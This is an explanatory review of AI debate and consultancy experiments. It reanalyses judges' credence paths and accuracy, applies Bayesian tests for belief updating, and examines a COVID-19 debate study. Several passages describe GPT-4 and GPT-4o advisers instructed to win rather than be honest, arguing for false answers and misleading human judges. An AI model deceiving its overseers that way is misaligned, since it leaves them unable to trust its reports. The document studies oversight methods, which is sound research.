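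Judges were overconfident in human debate too. Those who ended a debate at 95% or higher were right only 88% of the time. A judge who says 99% and is right 88% of the time gains 0.19 bits per question on average, while an equally accurate judge who says 88% gains 0.47. Across all final credences, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 11 percentage points in human debate and 16 or 17 in the other conditions.

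GPT-4's debates were still informative. Someone who saw only the verdicts, and knew that 78% of them were right, could put 0.78 on each chosen answer and gain 0.24 bits per debate. The same method would gain 0.37 bits per human debate, more than the 0.24 that the judges' own credences achieved there. The debates moved most judges to the correct side, but the judges' credences overstated how much they had learned. A developer with past results could correct for this by treating a judge's 99% as 88%, but a judge acting on their own credence would not have that correction.

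GPT-4 also quoted less evidence than human debaters did. It offered 127 characters of new quotation per round of debate, out of a possible 500, whereas human debaters offered 362. About a third of what it quoted in debates was repetition. It was also poor at arguing for false answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the false answer and 74% when it argued for the true one. Human consultants arguing for the false answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. The finding that debate was no better than consultancy with GPT-4 is therefore weak evidence about models that can argue a false case well.

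The difference in accuracy between human debate and human consultancy is only just significant (p = 0.04, or 0.049 after allowing for differences between judges). The information figures have no margins of error and are sensitive to a few extreme credences. If one of the 87 judges in GPT-4 debate had ended with a credence of 0.99 in the true answer instead of 0.01, the average gain per debate would have been 0.08 bits higher.

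### Stopping too soon

Michael and colleagues read every human debate that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled what went wrong, often giving one debate several labels. In 38% of these debates, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater, and in 46% the honest debater failed to present important evidence when needed. In 25%, the judge ended the debate after a single round. In another 8%, the judge switched to the other answer and ended the debate before either debater could reply to the new reasoning. Single-round debates can be found by counting rounds, but finding these last-minute switches requires the judge's belief path.

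In a debate about "The Avenger", for example, the judge started with a credence of 0.5, found the honest debater's opening weak, and ended the debate at 0.3, remarking that there was unlikely to be any follow-up. Another round would have carried a penalty of 0.05, which an expected gain of about four percentage points in confidence would have offset.

Michael and colleagues think such errors would be easy to prevent by requiring one more round after the opening or after a swing. They may be right, but the percentages are weak evidence because they correspond to only about six and two debates out of 24 and describe only the mistakes. Showing that stopping early is dangerous would also require knowing how often judges who stopped early were right. Among five human debates that the researchers published as a random sample, one ended after a single round with a credence of 0.99 and a correct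 verdict.

Experiments with a fixed number of rounds don't suggest that extra rounds help much on average. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, a 2024 study of debates between Llama 3 8B models, an AI judge was as accurate after one turn as after two. Khan and colleagues found that accuracy was no higher after three rounds than after one. Average accuracy could still stay the same if equal numbers of judgments changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

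### Why averages by round mislead

If judges choose when to stop, plotting the average credence in the truth after each round across the 413 belief paths can show a trend in the wrong direction.

In a hypothetical example, 100 judges all start at 0.5. After one round, 60 of them reach 0.95 and stop, while the other 40 are still at 0.5. A second round takes those 40 to 0.6. Although no judge moved away from the truth, the plotted average falls sharply, from 0.77 after round one to 0.60 after round two, because the second average includes only the 40 judges who continued.

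Coenen and Gureckis (2021), in *The distorting effects of deciding to stop sampling information*, found the general version of this in two experiments. When people collect evidence to choose between two options, the average of what they see can become correlated with how much they collect. In debate, sessions may run longer on hard questions, which also leave judges less confident. Comparing short debates with long ones would then make it look as though arguing did harm.

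One remedy is to keep every judge in the average and carry forward the last credence of those who have stopped. In the example, this gives 0.81 after round two. This method assumes that the judges who stopped would not have changed their minds, which is uncertain for a judge who stopped too soon. A safer comparison follows the same judges from one round to the next, though it describes only the judges who wanted to continue.

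Bits per round has a related problem, since the judge chooses the number of rounds, which is the divisor. Human consultancy shows a small gain per round (0.01), but its average score without the charge, −1.04, implies a small loss per session. Both can be true if the longest sessions went badly, because dividing a large loss by many rounds gives a small loss per round. The gain per session, reported with the number of rounds, is easier to interpret when comparing protocols.

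### Whose beliefs the paths describe

Because the stories were invented and hidden from the judges, the judges had almost no information at the start. Their first credence was between 0.45 and 0.55 in 91% of debates. The experiment is therefore a fair test of whether people can learn from debaters who know more than they do, but it is nearly useless for estimating a correction rate or a reversal rate, since hardly any judges began with an answer they could change. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a later experiment, recruited judges who already held firm views about COVID-19.

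The debaters could also see each credence as the judge gave it. In "The Cool War", the honest debater responded to the judge's 0.3 with open disbelief and explained the evidence again, and that explanation changed the judge's mind. The debate might have gone differently if the judge had not reported a credence. Showing credences to the debaters suits a protocol in which judges are meant to guide them, but it also made the measurement part of what the experiment tested.

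Judges can also use visible credences to bargain with debaters. Michael and colleagues point out that the scoring rule gives judges no reason to misreport mid-session. It also gives them little reason to be careful, because only the last credence counts. In one GPT-4 consultancy, a judge who had threatened to vote against the consultant for repeating itself put 0.99 on the true answer after the third argument, returned to 0.5 after the fourth, and eventually chose the false answer. The 0.99 may have been a belief or a way to demand better evidence. Even final credences can reflect more than belief. One judge in the random sample gave 0.99 to the correct answer while explaining that the debate had taken too long and that the other debater's emojis were annoying.

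Judges learned the correct answer after every session and discussed failures as a group, which helped them improve. They were closer to trained overseers than to members of the public, and each judge's later credence paths were not independent of their earlier ones.

The researchers also did not assign sessions to the four conditions fully at random. They added consultancy in June 2023 and the GPT-4 debaters in July, and the group of participants changed over those months. When the regular feedback sessions began, participants had plenty of practice with human debates but were still learning how to question consultants and AI systems. Some of human debate's advantage could come from that practice.

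### What has become of the data

Michael, Rein and Bowman (2023) released the dataset, and New York University's public archive holds a copy. Michael and Rein later reused it in a project with Samuel Arnesen, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, which used 97 of the debates and 98 of the consultancies to train models to argue. The project also combined the human judgements with those from Khan and colleagues' experiment to train a version of GPT-4-Turbo as a judge with better-calibrated probabilities. This work needed the judges' verdicts and how confident they were, but not a record of how they had reached those verdicts.

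There seems to be no published reanalysis of the credence paths. Using the files, one could count how often judges crossed 0.5 in each direction and how many of those crossings later reversed, and check whether judges who stopped after one round were wrong more often than the rest. One could also test whether judges moved by about as much as the evidence justified, but that requires a standard for how a rational judge's credence should move.

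## Testing belief paths against Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how a rational person's credence responds to evidence. The judge multiplies their prior odds on an answer by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the answer were true than if it were false. Suppose a debater could produce a certain quotation four times as often when defending a true answer as when defending a false one. A judge with a credence of 0.5 (odds of 1 to 1) should move to 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1) on hearing it.

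Nobody can say exactly what likelihood ratio to assign to an argument about a short story, so an experimenter can't check each step of a judge's path. But credences that follow Bayes' rule have a statistical pattern, which an experimenter can look for without knowing how good the arguments were.

### The judge cannot predict the next change, but the experimenter can

A rational judge's current belief equals the average belief they expect to hold after the next round. If a judge at 0.6 expected to be at 0.7 on average after the next round, they would already have reason to be at 0.7. The judge may think a rise is more likely than a fall, but then the possible fall has to be larger than the possible rise. For example, a judge at 0.75 might have a 5/8 chance of rising to 0.9 and a 3/8 chance of falling to 0.5, which averages to 0.75. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

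An experimenter who knows the true answer should expect judges who follow Bayes' rule to move toward it on average. Suppose each round of a debate gives the judge one clue, clues point to the true answer three times out of four, and the judge knows this. Out of 16 judges who start at 0.5, on average nine will see two good clues and reach 0.9, six will see one of each and return to 0.5, and one will see two misleading clues and fall to 0.1 despite reasoning as well as the others. Average credence in the true answer rises from 0.5 to 0.625 after the first clue and to 0.70 after the second.

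Even perfect judges will therefore produce some harmful reversals, so a reversal rate above zero does not show that anybody reasoned badly. Of the judges who give the true answer a probability of 0.75, one in 16 will see two misleading clues next and drop to 0.25.

### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned the no-prediction property into a test. They define two quantities for a path of credences *p*<sub>0</sub>, *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on:

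movement = (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>)² + (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)² + …

uncertainty = *p*(1 − *p*)

Uncertainty is 0.25 at a credence of 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. If a judge follows Bayes' rule and correctly understands how the evidence arises, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, so a judge who keeps changing their mind should, on average, become more certain.

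| Path | Squared changes | Movement | Uncertainty at start and end | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.8, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25, 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.04 + 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.25, 0.09 | 0.16 |

The first path has far more movement than reduction, and the second has half as much movement as reduction. Neither path is evidence of a mistake, because the equality holds on average over many paths, not for each one. If four judges followed the first path for every 17 who followed the second, the group's average movement and average reduction would be equal. In the example with two clues, the judges who end at 0.9 or 0.1 have a movement of 0.085 and a reduction of 0.16, while those who return to 0.5 have a movement of 0.125 and no reduction. Across all the judges, movement and reduction both average 0.10.

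The proof takes one line of algebra. For a single step from *p* to *q*:

movement − reduction = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

The judge knows *p*, and the expected value of *q* is *p*, so the right-hand side averages zero. The difference, which Augenblick and Rabin call excess movement, is positive when credences tend to drift back towards 0.5 and negative when they tend to drift further from it, so the test can detect either error.

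If a well-calibrated judge gives one of two answers a credence of *p*, that answer is true with probability *p*. The judge's credence in the true answer therefore averages *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which equals 1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*). Since uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), average credence in the true answer should rise by 0.02 for every 0.01 that average uncertainty falls. In the example with clues, uncertainty falls by 0.10 and credence in the true answer rises by 0.20. Judges are overconfident if they grow more certain without a matching rise in their average credence in the true answer.

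A step that starts at exactly 0.5 always has zero excess movement, because 2*p* − 1 is then zero. The test would therefore not flag a judge's jump from 0.5 to 0.99 after an opening statement. This matters for debate, where judges often begin near 0.5. The remedy is to add the true answer to the path as a last step, with a credence of 1 or 0. If judges who say 0.99 are right only 88% of the time, that last step adds about 0.11 of excess movement on average, compared with zero if they were right 99% of the time.

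Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014 and updated their probabilities as news came in. Movement was 20% greater than the reduction in uncertainty. Excess movement also seemed to be a trait of individual forecasters, since those who showed it in the first half of a year tended to show it in the second.

A single debate will almost never be enough to show that a judge departs from Bayes' rule. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a Bayesian whose path starts at 0.5 and ends with the truth has less than a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.07. A judge who ends up on the right side would have to swing between 0.1 and 0.9 three times to exceed that. Even testing a group takes many paths. In simulations of people who gave each signal about 85% of its proper weight, the test detected the error in 13% of samples of ten paths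 and 63% of samples of 100. Those paths were much longer than a debate, so an experiment on debate would probably need more paths.

### Why judges may stop when they like

Averages by round can mislead when judges choose how many rounds to hear. The movement test does not have this problem, because the equality holds from any point in a path onwards, whatever has happened so far, and a judge who has stopped adds nothing to either side of the equality.

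Suppose the judges in the example stop as soon as they reach 0.75 on the first answer. Half of them stop after one clue, with movement and reduction both equal to 0.0625. The other half are at 0.25 and hear a second clue, which takes them to 0.1 with probability 5/8 or back to 0.5 with probability 3/8. Average movement and average reduction in this second step are both 0.0375. The stopping rule changes how much the judges learn, but average movement still equals average reduction.

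This makes the New York University credences well suited to the test. The test can be limited to second-round changes among judges who asked for a second round, because they made that choice before the change. Using only the last change before each judge stopped would be invalid, because judges may stop in response to a large change, and selecting on that would bias the result.

### Weak arguments and strong ones

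Judges who fail the test may not all fail in the same direction. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, showed 500 people a card from one of two decks and asked how likely it was that the card came from each. The decks contained different proportions of spades and diamonds, which the researchers changed to vary the correct answer from barely above 0.5 to about 0.95.

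Nearly everyone moved in the right direction, but by the wrong amount. Measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, people treated the weakest cards as more than twice as informative as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as informative. The switch from overreaction to underreaction came where the correct credence was 0.64. On the fitted curve, people reach about 0.565 when the correct credence is 0.55, and only about 0.83 when it is 0.9.

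The proposed explanation is that people can tell which way evidence points but have only a rough idea of its strength, so they treat all evidence as closer to medium strength than it is. The pattern also appeared when 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning after each made or missed shot. They gave first-quarter shots about 1.6 times the proper weight and fourth-quarter shots, which matter more, less than two-thirds of the proper weight.

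In debate, this predicts that judges will change their minds too much over a long exchange of minor points and too little in a short debate settled by one decisive quotation. If the opening statements contain most of the useful evidence, as they did for the AI judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, judges should underreact at first and overreact later in the same debate. The two errors could cancel in a total over the whole debate, so running the test separately for each round is more informative.

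I would not put much weight on these predictions yet. Augenblick and colleagues also found that people respond less to several cards shown together than to one card of the same total strength. A judge who reports only once, at the end of a long debate, might therefore underreact to the same minor points that a judge reporting after each one would overreact to. Their theory also assumes that people know which way the evidence points. They expect underreaction in general when people don't know this, as when a judge wonders whether a debater's silence on a point is an admission.

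### Noise that resembles a change of mind

People round their answers, guess, and drag sliders slightly too far. Suppose a judge's real credence stays at 0.6, but each report comes out as 0.55 or 0.65 at random, so the variance of the error is 0.0025. Two successive reports differ by 0.1 half the time, which makes the average squared change 0.005 even though the judge's credence hasn't changed.

In general, independent errors add about twice their variance to movement at each step, because each change includes the errors in two reports. They also affect measured uncertainty, but by roughly the same amount at the start and the end, so the reduction hardly changes. With a standard deviation of 0.1, three rounds would add about 0.06 to movement, which is more than a third of the reduction of 0.16 in the two paths above. (The equivalent problem for yes-or-no answers is classification error.)

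Augenblick and Rabin think that ordinary noise matters little. In one simulation, reports that mostly fell within a band 0.1 wide raised movement by about 2%, and a band 0.2 wide raised it by about 8%. The band would have to be nearly 0.5 wide to explain the forecasters' 20%. They add that the test should count random fluctuations in a person's actual beliefs as a departure from Bayes' rule.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate the noise from the paths themselves and subtract it in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*. A report that is too high by accident makes one change too large and the next too small, so noise makes successive changes partly cancel, and the amount of cancelling indicates the amount of noise. When they added noise to the credences of a simulated rational agent, its excess movement was 0.024 per step before the correction and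 about zero after it.

This correction for noise is hard to apply to debate judges because real overreaction can produce the same zigzag. A judge who is too impressed by one debater and moves back after hearing the other will also show successive changes that cancel, so the correction might remove the overreaction an experimenter wants to find. Asking judges for a credence twice, with no argument in between, would measure noise more directly, though judges who remember their first answer may repeat it.

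### A second test: regress the change on the prior

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use the same no-prediction property in a simpler way. They fit a straight line through many updates:

change in credence = *a* + *b* × credence before

For a rational judge, *b* should be zero. A positive slope means that people who already favour an answer tend to move further towards it, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. A negative slope means that high credences tend to fall and low ones to rise, as they would if people had overreacted earlier. The first round of most debates is also useless for this test, because the judges all start near 0.5 and their prior credences vary too little to fit a line.

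He et al. applied this test to language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. Another model read their reasoning and scored the belief it expressed. When a model reasoned alone, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups. When it debated a copy of itself, none of the 18 slopes for forecasting questions differed significantly from zero, but 11 of the 18 for decisions on academic papers were significantly positive. These results concern beliefs expressed by models, not by human judges. Akke et al. found the opposite error in 2026 models, including GPT-5.4, that had to choose chemistry and biology experiments. Those models overreacted to new data even after the correction for noise.

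Noise in the reports pushes the slope below zero, because a report that is too high by chance is usually followed by a lower one. If true credences have a standard deviation of 0.2 and reporting errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, rational judges will show a slope of −0.2. Akke and colleagues avoid this bias by using the judge's previous report to predict the current one, because the error in that earlier report is not part of the change being studied.

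A less obvious mistake is to record every credence as a credence in the true answer, as debate experimenters usually do when presenting their data. In the example with clues, a perfect judge at 0.25 on the true answer rises by 0.15 on average at the next clue, and one at 0.75 rises by 0.05. The slope is again −0.2, this time without any noise. The regression requires credences in an answer picked without regard to the truth, such as the one listed first. The movement test gives the same result either way, because replacing *p* with 1 − *p* changes neither movement nor uncertainty.

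### Coherent and misled

A judge can fail the test without breaking Bayes' rule. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) cites a result by the economist Pooya Molavi that almost any set of beliefs is consistent with Bayes' rule under some, possibly wrong, model of where the evidence comes from. The exception is when a person comes to believe something they had completely ruled out. For example, a judge who thinks debaters are more honest than they are could apply Bayes' rule correctly and still show excess movement. This ambiguity is tolerable when assessing debate, because the judge's credences are unreliable as they stand whether the judge broke the rule or had a wrong model.

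Passing the test is less informative than failing it. A judge who stays at 0.5 throughout shows no belief movement and no uncertainty reduction, so they pass without learning anything. Augenblick and Rabin point out that someone who overlooks a piece of evidence will also pass if they respond properly to the rest.

Judges can pass the test while moving steadily towards the wrong answer. Suppose the judges in the example treat every clue as evidence for the opposite answer. Their average credence in the truth falls from 0.5 to 0.30 instead of rising to 0.70, but movement and reduction are still both 0.10 because their paths are mirror images of the correct ones. The selection of evidence could have a similar effect even if judges misread nothing. In most of the debates that Khan and colleagues' judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly. A judge who gave each quotation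 the weight it seemed to deserve could have followed the path 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 towards the false answer.

Adding the true answer as a last step reveals the judges who read the clues backwards. Their total movement becomes 0.65, while their total reduction in uncertainty is 0.25. For judges who read the clues correctly, both figures are 0.25. But an experimenter who knows the true answer can find the problem more simply by checking whether the judges' credence in that answer rose.

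## Judges with strong prior views: the COVID-19 experiment

The judges in New York started close to 0.5, so hardly any of them began with a right answer they could abandon. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues chose COVID-19, a subject on which people already had opinions. They recruited judges with mainstream or sceptical views about it and asked them for an answer and a confidence rating before and after every session.

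### The judges and the claims

The researchers screened 650 people and kept 68 as judges, half with mainstream scientific views and half with sceptical ones. People counted as sceptics if they believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. All 68 judged consultancies, and the researchers then chose 51 of them to judge debates, based on their thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning. Each stage produced 448 usable sessions, split almost evenly between the two groups.

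Each judge began a session by reading a claim, calling it true or false, and rating their confidence from 0 to 100. One claim was that infected people who feel well may carry as much virus in the nose, throat and lungs as people with symptoms. In debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds. (OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it is far weaker than the models of December 2026.) In consultancy, a single copy argued for an answer picked at random, and the judge wrote a comment or question in each round. After the third round, the judge called the claim true or false again and gave a new confidence rating. A session took about 11 minutes.

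The judges did not see the underlying sources. The models could cite web pages from a prepared pool, which included misinformation supporting the false answer. The researchers told the models that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty". They also used GPT-4o to expand short search results into passages long enough to cite. They tried to keep these passages faithful to the originals, but the evidence was still less reliable than in Khan and colleagues' experiment, where software checked each quotation against the story.

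Judges with strong views about COVID-19 did not necessarily have strong views about a particular claim. GPT-4o matched the claims to the survey questions each judge had answered, but some claims had little to do with the views that defined the two camps. A person can be certain that vaccines don't work and have no idea whether men produce more antibodies than women, which was another of the claims. After consultancy, the sceptics were, if anything, more accurate than the other camp, so the camps can't be treated as one that knew the answers and one that was mistaken.

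### Two versions of the paper

The paper's versions differ on who judged the claims about climate change. In the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, the researchers report that humans judged both COVID-19 and climate claims, and that debate outperformed consultancy by 4–10%. In a longer preprint, they say that they used human judges only for COVID-19 and ran the climate tests with AI judges.

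The upper end of the published range, ten points, matches the COVID-19 result, so the lower end, 4%, is presumably the human result for climate change. In the preprint's climate results, the judges were GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Both did better when a consultant argued for the right answer and much worse when it argued for the wrong one, and debate made their accuracy steadier. Of the climate claims, 146 were true and 37 were false, so a judge who called every claim true would have been right about 80% of the time.

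The COVID-19 figures below come from the preprint. Several also appear in the published abstract, including the 70.1% accuracy after debate, the advantages of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptical judges, and the accuracy of AI judges with human-like personas (78.5%) and without them (69.8%).

### Where debate's advantage came from

Judges became more accurate during debates and slightly less accurate during consultancies. The percentages in this table come from the researchers, and the counts are calculated from them.

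| Protocol | Sessions | Right before | Right after | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 448 | 63.2% (283) | 70.1% (314) | +31 sessions |
| Consultancy | 448 | 61.4% (275) | 60.0% (269) | −6 sessions |

Corrections outnumbered harmful reversals by 31 sessions in debate but fell short of them by six in consultancy, a difference of 37 sessions between the two protocols.

Most of that difference arose because mainstream judges abandoned correct answers less often in debate than in consultancy. These harmful reversals occurred in 8.6% of their debate sessions (20 of 232) and 22.9% of their consultancies (52 of 227), a difference of 32 sessions. The mainstream judges' corrections and all of the sceptics' changes together account for the remaining five.

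These percentages are shares of all sessions, while the reversal rate counts only judges who started with the correct answer. If mainstream judges started about as accurate as the whole sample, their reversal rate was roughly 14% in debate and 37% in consultancy.

Among sceptical judges, the pattern of flows did not differ significantly between the protocols. In the published abstract, the researchers write that debate helps sceptical judges "who initially misjudge claims" move towards accurate views, and give a figure of +4.7%. In the preprint, that figure is how much better sceptics did in debate than in consultancy, not how far they moved during a debate. With about 220 sessions per protocol, chance would produce a gap of at least 4.7 points roughly three times in ten, even if every session came from a different person.

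The results also do not show that debate works for mainstream judges but fails for sceptics. The researchers modelled how the odds of a right verdict depended on the judge's views and the protocol. Mainstream judges had 0.70 times the sceptics' odds of being right after consultancy and 1.10 times after debate. The estimated ratio of the second figure to the first is 1.55, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.87 to 2.74. The interval includes 1, which would mean that debate improved the odds equally for both groups. Debate may therefore help both groups equally, even though its measured advantage was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics.

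The transcripts suggest that judges might hold on to right answers in debate partly because they hear someone dispute the misleading case. The researchers had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash label the persuasive strategies in each session. Both models labeled debaters as presenting conflicting evidence on 67% of claims, compared with 43–56% for consultants, and rarely found emotional appeals in either protocol. But the labels don't measure which arguments changed judges' minds.

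### How much depends on the bad adviser

About half of the judges who were initially correct had a consultant who agreed with them, so the pooled figures understate the danger of a misleading consultant.

The published totals allow a rough estimate of how often a misleading consultant changed the mind of a judge who began right. If 61.4% of mainstream judges began right, as in the consultancy sample as a whole, then half of them, or about 31% of all sessions, faced a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. If all the harmful reversals happened in those sessions, the consultant persuaded about three-quarters of those judges (22.9 out of 30.7). Even if every mainstream judge had begun right, the figure would be 46%. In debate, every judge who began right heard a case for the wrong answer, and only about 14% switched to it.

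By the same reasoning, the result depends on the adviser being wrong half the time. If harmful reversals happen only when the adviser is wrong, their number is proportional to the adviser's error rate. An adviser who was wrong 19% of the time would produce harmful reversals in about 8.7% of sessions, compared with 8.6% for debate. Below that error rate, consultancy would cause fewer harmful reversals than debate did, and it would probably produce more corrections too, since the adviser would argue for the truth more often.

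This is only an extrapolation, because an adviser might be more persuasive when arguing for an answer it had chosen, or judges might trust it more once they learned it was usually right.

### When a rating of 20 means "barely sure"

The researchers also recorded the judges' confidence, which could reveal changes too small to alter a verdict. For example, a judge might be wrong both before and after a debate but much less sure afterwards.

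Truth-aligned confidence combines a judge's answer and confidence rating into one number for how far the judge leans towards the truth. The simplest rule is to use the rating itself when the answer is right and 100 minus the rating when the answer is wrong, so a judge who is 90% sure of a wrong answer gets 10.

This works if the rating is the probability that the chosen answer is right. On a true-or-false question, such a rating should never fall below 50, because a judge who thinks "true" has only a 20% chance of being right should choose "false". But judges may instead take 0 on a slider from 0 to 100 to mean a pure guess and 100 to mean certainty. A judge who does so and reports 20 has a credence of about 0.6 in their chosen answer.

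A judge might move gradually from the wrong answer to the right one. Before a debate, they give the wrong answer with a rating of 90. Halfway through, they would still give the wrong answer, but with a rating of 20. At the end, they give the right answer with a rating of 60.

| Moment | Answer | Rating | Truth-aligned confidence | Credence in the truth if 0 means a guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Wrong | 90 | 10 | 0.05 |
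| Halfway | Wrong | 20 | 80 | 0.40 |
| After | Right | 60 | 60 | 0.80 |

Truth-aligned confidence leaps to 80 while the judge is still wrong, then falls when they reach the right answer. The last column rises throughout, as it should. (It starts from 0.5 and adds half the rating for a right answer, or subtracts half for a wrong one, after turning the rating into a fraction.)

A signed version of the measure, which counts a rating as positive for a right answer and negative for a wrong one, would also give the right order, at −90, −20 and +60. But the signed score rises from −50 to +50 when a judge moves from 50% sure of the wrong answer to 50% sure of the right one, and if judges do mean their ratings as probabilities, that judge has not changed their mind.

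No formula can correct for not knowing what the judges meant by their ratings. Counting the ratings below 50 would help, because a judge who gives one is not reporting the probability of being right. If there are very few, the simple rule is probably safe. If there are many, some judges were using the other scale, and it would be unclear how to read a 70 from any judge.

### What the Brier scores can show

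The same ambiguity affects calibration, which the researchers summarised with the Brier score, the average squared error of the stated probabilities:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)²

Here *p* is the probability the judge gives to their own answer, and *y* is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A judge who says 90% scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25 either way. Like the logarithmic score used in New York, the Brier score gives judges the best expected result when they report the probabilities they believe, but its penalty for a single answer is never more than 1.

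The judges' scores, with their ratings treated as probabilities, improved during debate and got much worse during consultancy.

| Protocol | Before | After | After, if every judge had stated the group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.272 | 0.231 | 0.210 |
| Consultancy | 0.266 | 0.335 | 0.240 |

Both groups started with scores worse than 0.25, although about 62% of their answers were right. After debate, the judges scored slightly better than if they had said 50% every time, but worse than if they had all said 70%. After consultancy, the judges scored far worse than they would have with either of those fixed answers.

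The score worsened too much after consultancy for the small fall in accuracy to explain it. If six more of the 448 answers had become wrong and nothing else had changed, the score could have risen by at most about 0.013, but it rose by 0.069. In the preprint's calibration plots, judges were markedly overconfident at the high end of the scale after consultancy, so many seem to have become surer of wrong answers.

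This interpretation depends on the plots, because the score alone has two opposite explanations. Suppose all the judges in a group gave the same rating and 60% of them were right. Their Brier score would be 0.335 if they all said 91, which would be extreme overconfidence, but also if they all said 29. If those judges used 0 to mean a guess, a rating of 29 would be a credence of about 0.65, close to their real accuracy. Converting the ratings to credences would give a Brier score of about 0.24, nearly the best possible for a group that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

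Misreading the scale can reverse a comparison. For example, two groups might both be right 60% of the time, with one giving ratings of 20 and the other ratings of 70. If the ratings are read as probabilities, the Brier scores are 0.40 for the hesitant group and 0.25 for the confident one. If 0 means a guess, the ratings correspond to credences of 0.60 and 0.85. The scores are then 0.24 and about 0.30, and the hesitant group is better calibrated. Misreading the scale could therefore make a protocol look harmful when it had made judges suitably cautious.

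This probably doesn't explain the whole difference between debate and consultancy. Both used the same slider, and all 51 debate judges had already used it in consultancies. But the exact values of 0.231 and 0.335, and whether they fall above or below 0.25, depend on reading the scale in a way that some judges may not have. The changes in answers don't have this problem, since "true" and "false" mean the same thing to everybody.

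### Drifting back without persuasion

Some movement would have appeared even if the judges had spent the 11 minutes doing nothing, because of regression to the mean. An answer or rating reflects both a person's stable opinion and passing influences, such as a careless reading or a slip on the slider. When people give extreme first answers, passing influences have, on average, pushed them in that direction. Those influences will usually be weaker or point the other way the next time, so the group's answers move back towards the average.

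For example, suppose confidence ratings average 65, and half of the variation between them comes from stable differences and half from noise. Judges who first give a rating of 95 are 30 points above average. Only half of that distance is stable, so their second ratings will average 80. Judges who first give 35 will average 50 the second time. An experimenter who looked only at the first group might conclude that debate makes overconfident people less confident, and one who looked only at the second might conclude that it makes hesitant people more confident.

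Guessing can make the correction rate higher than the reversal rate even when nobody learns anything. Suppose that 60 out of 100 judges have firm beliefs, of which 42 are right and 18 wrong, and the other 40 guess both times. On average, 62 answers are right in the first wave. Ten of the guessers then move from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right, so the net change is zero. The correction rate is nevertheless 10/38, or 26%, and the reversal rate is 10/62, or 16%.

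A result for judges who began wrong means little alone, because they can only stay where they are or improve, so any random change in their answers counts as progress. Splitting the rates by initial confidence has the same weakness, because less confident judges are more likely to be guessing and will have higher correction and reversal rates even without a debate. The useful comparison is between judges in the two protocols who started with the same answer and similar confidence.

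Selecting judges for their sceptical survey answers is less of a problem. Some would have given milder answers to the same survey a week later, but the researchers measured change from a new answer to each claim, which the judges gave after selection.

Noise could account for the harmful reversals in debate but hardly for those in consultancy. If some mainstream judges guessed both before and after the session and the rest never changed their minds, about a third would have to be guessing to produce harmful reversals in 8.6% of debate sessions, and more than nine in ten to produce them in 22.9% of consultancy sessions. It is hard to believe that so many judges had no view on the claims either before or after hearing a consultant.

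Consultancy is a partial control, since regression to the mean should affect both protocols. It would be a better control if the researchers had assigned judges at random. The debate judges had practised on several consultancies, and done well at them, before seeing a debate. Their starting accuracy was almost the same as in the consultancy sessions, which suggests that they knew no more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at weighing arguments. A group that answered twice without hearing any argument would show how much change to expect from noise and from being asked again, which a judge might take as a hint to reconsider.

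### Fewer people than sessions

The 896 sessions came from only 68 people. Judges completed an average of 6.6 consultancies each, and those who went on to debates completed an average of 8.8 debates. Some people are easier to persuade than others, so nine verdicts from one judge contain less information about judges in general than nine verdicts from nine judges. A judge who learned something about masks in one session might also use it in the next.

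Survey statisticians allow for this with a design effect. If each judge completes *m* sessions, and a share *ρ* of the variation in outcomes comes from lasting differences between judges, then:

equivalent number of independent sessions = total sessions ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

When *ρ* is 0, every session counts as an independent observation. When it is 1, all of a judge's sessions have the same outcome, so 448 debates provide no more information than 51 independent ones. The table applies three illustrative values of *ρ* to the 10.1-point gap between accuracy after debate and accuracy after consultancy.

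| Share of variation due to the judge | Equivalent debates | Equivalent consultancies | 95% interval for debate's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 448 | 448 | 4 to 16 points |
| 0.1 | 252 | 287 | 2 to 18 points |
| 0.3 | 134 | 167 | −1 to 21 points |

Debate's overall advantage holds up if the dependence between sessions with the same judge is modest, but not if it is large. The intervals in the last two rows are probably somewhat too wide, because the same people judged both protocols and some of the differences between judges cancel out. The researchers' regressions handle the repeated judging properly by including a separate term for each judge. A simple test that treats all 448 sessions as if they came from different people would exaggerate the certainty of any result, including the difference in harmful reversals.

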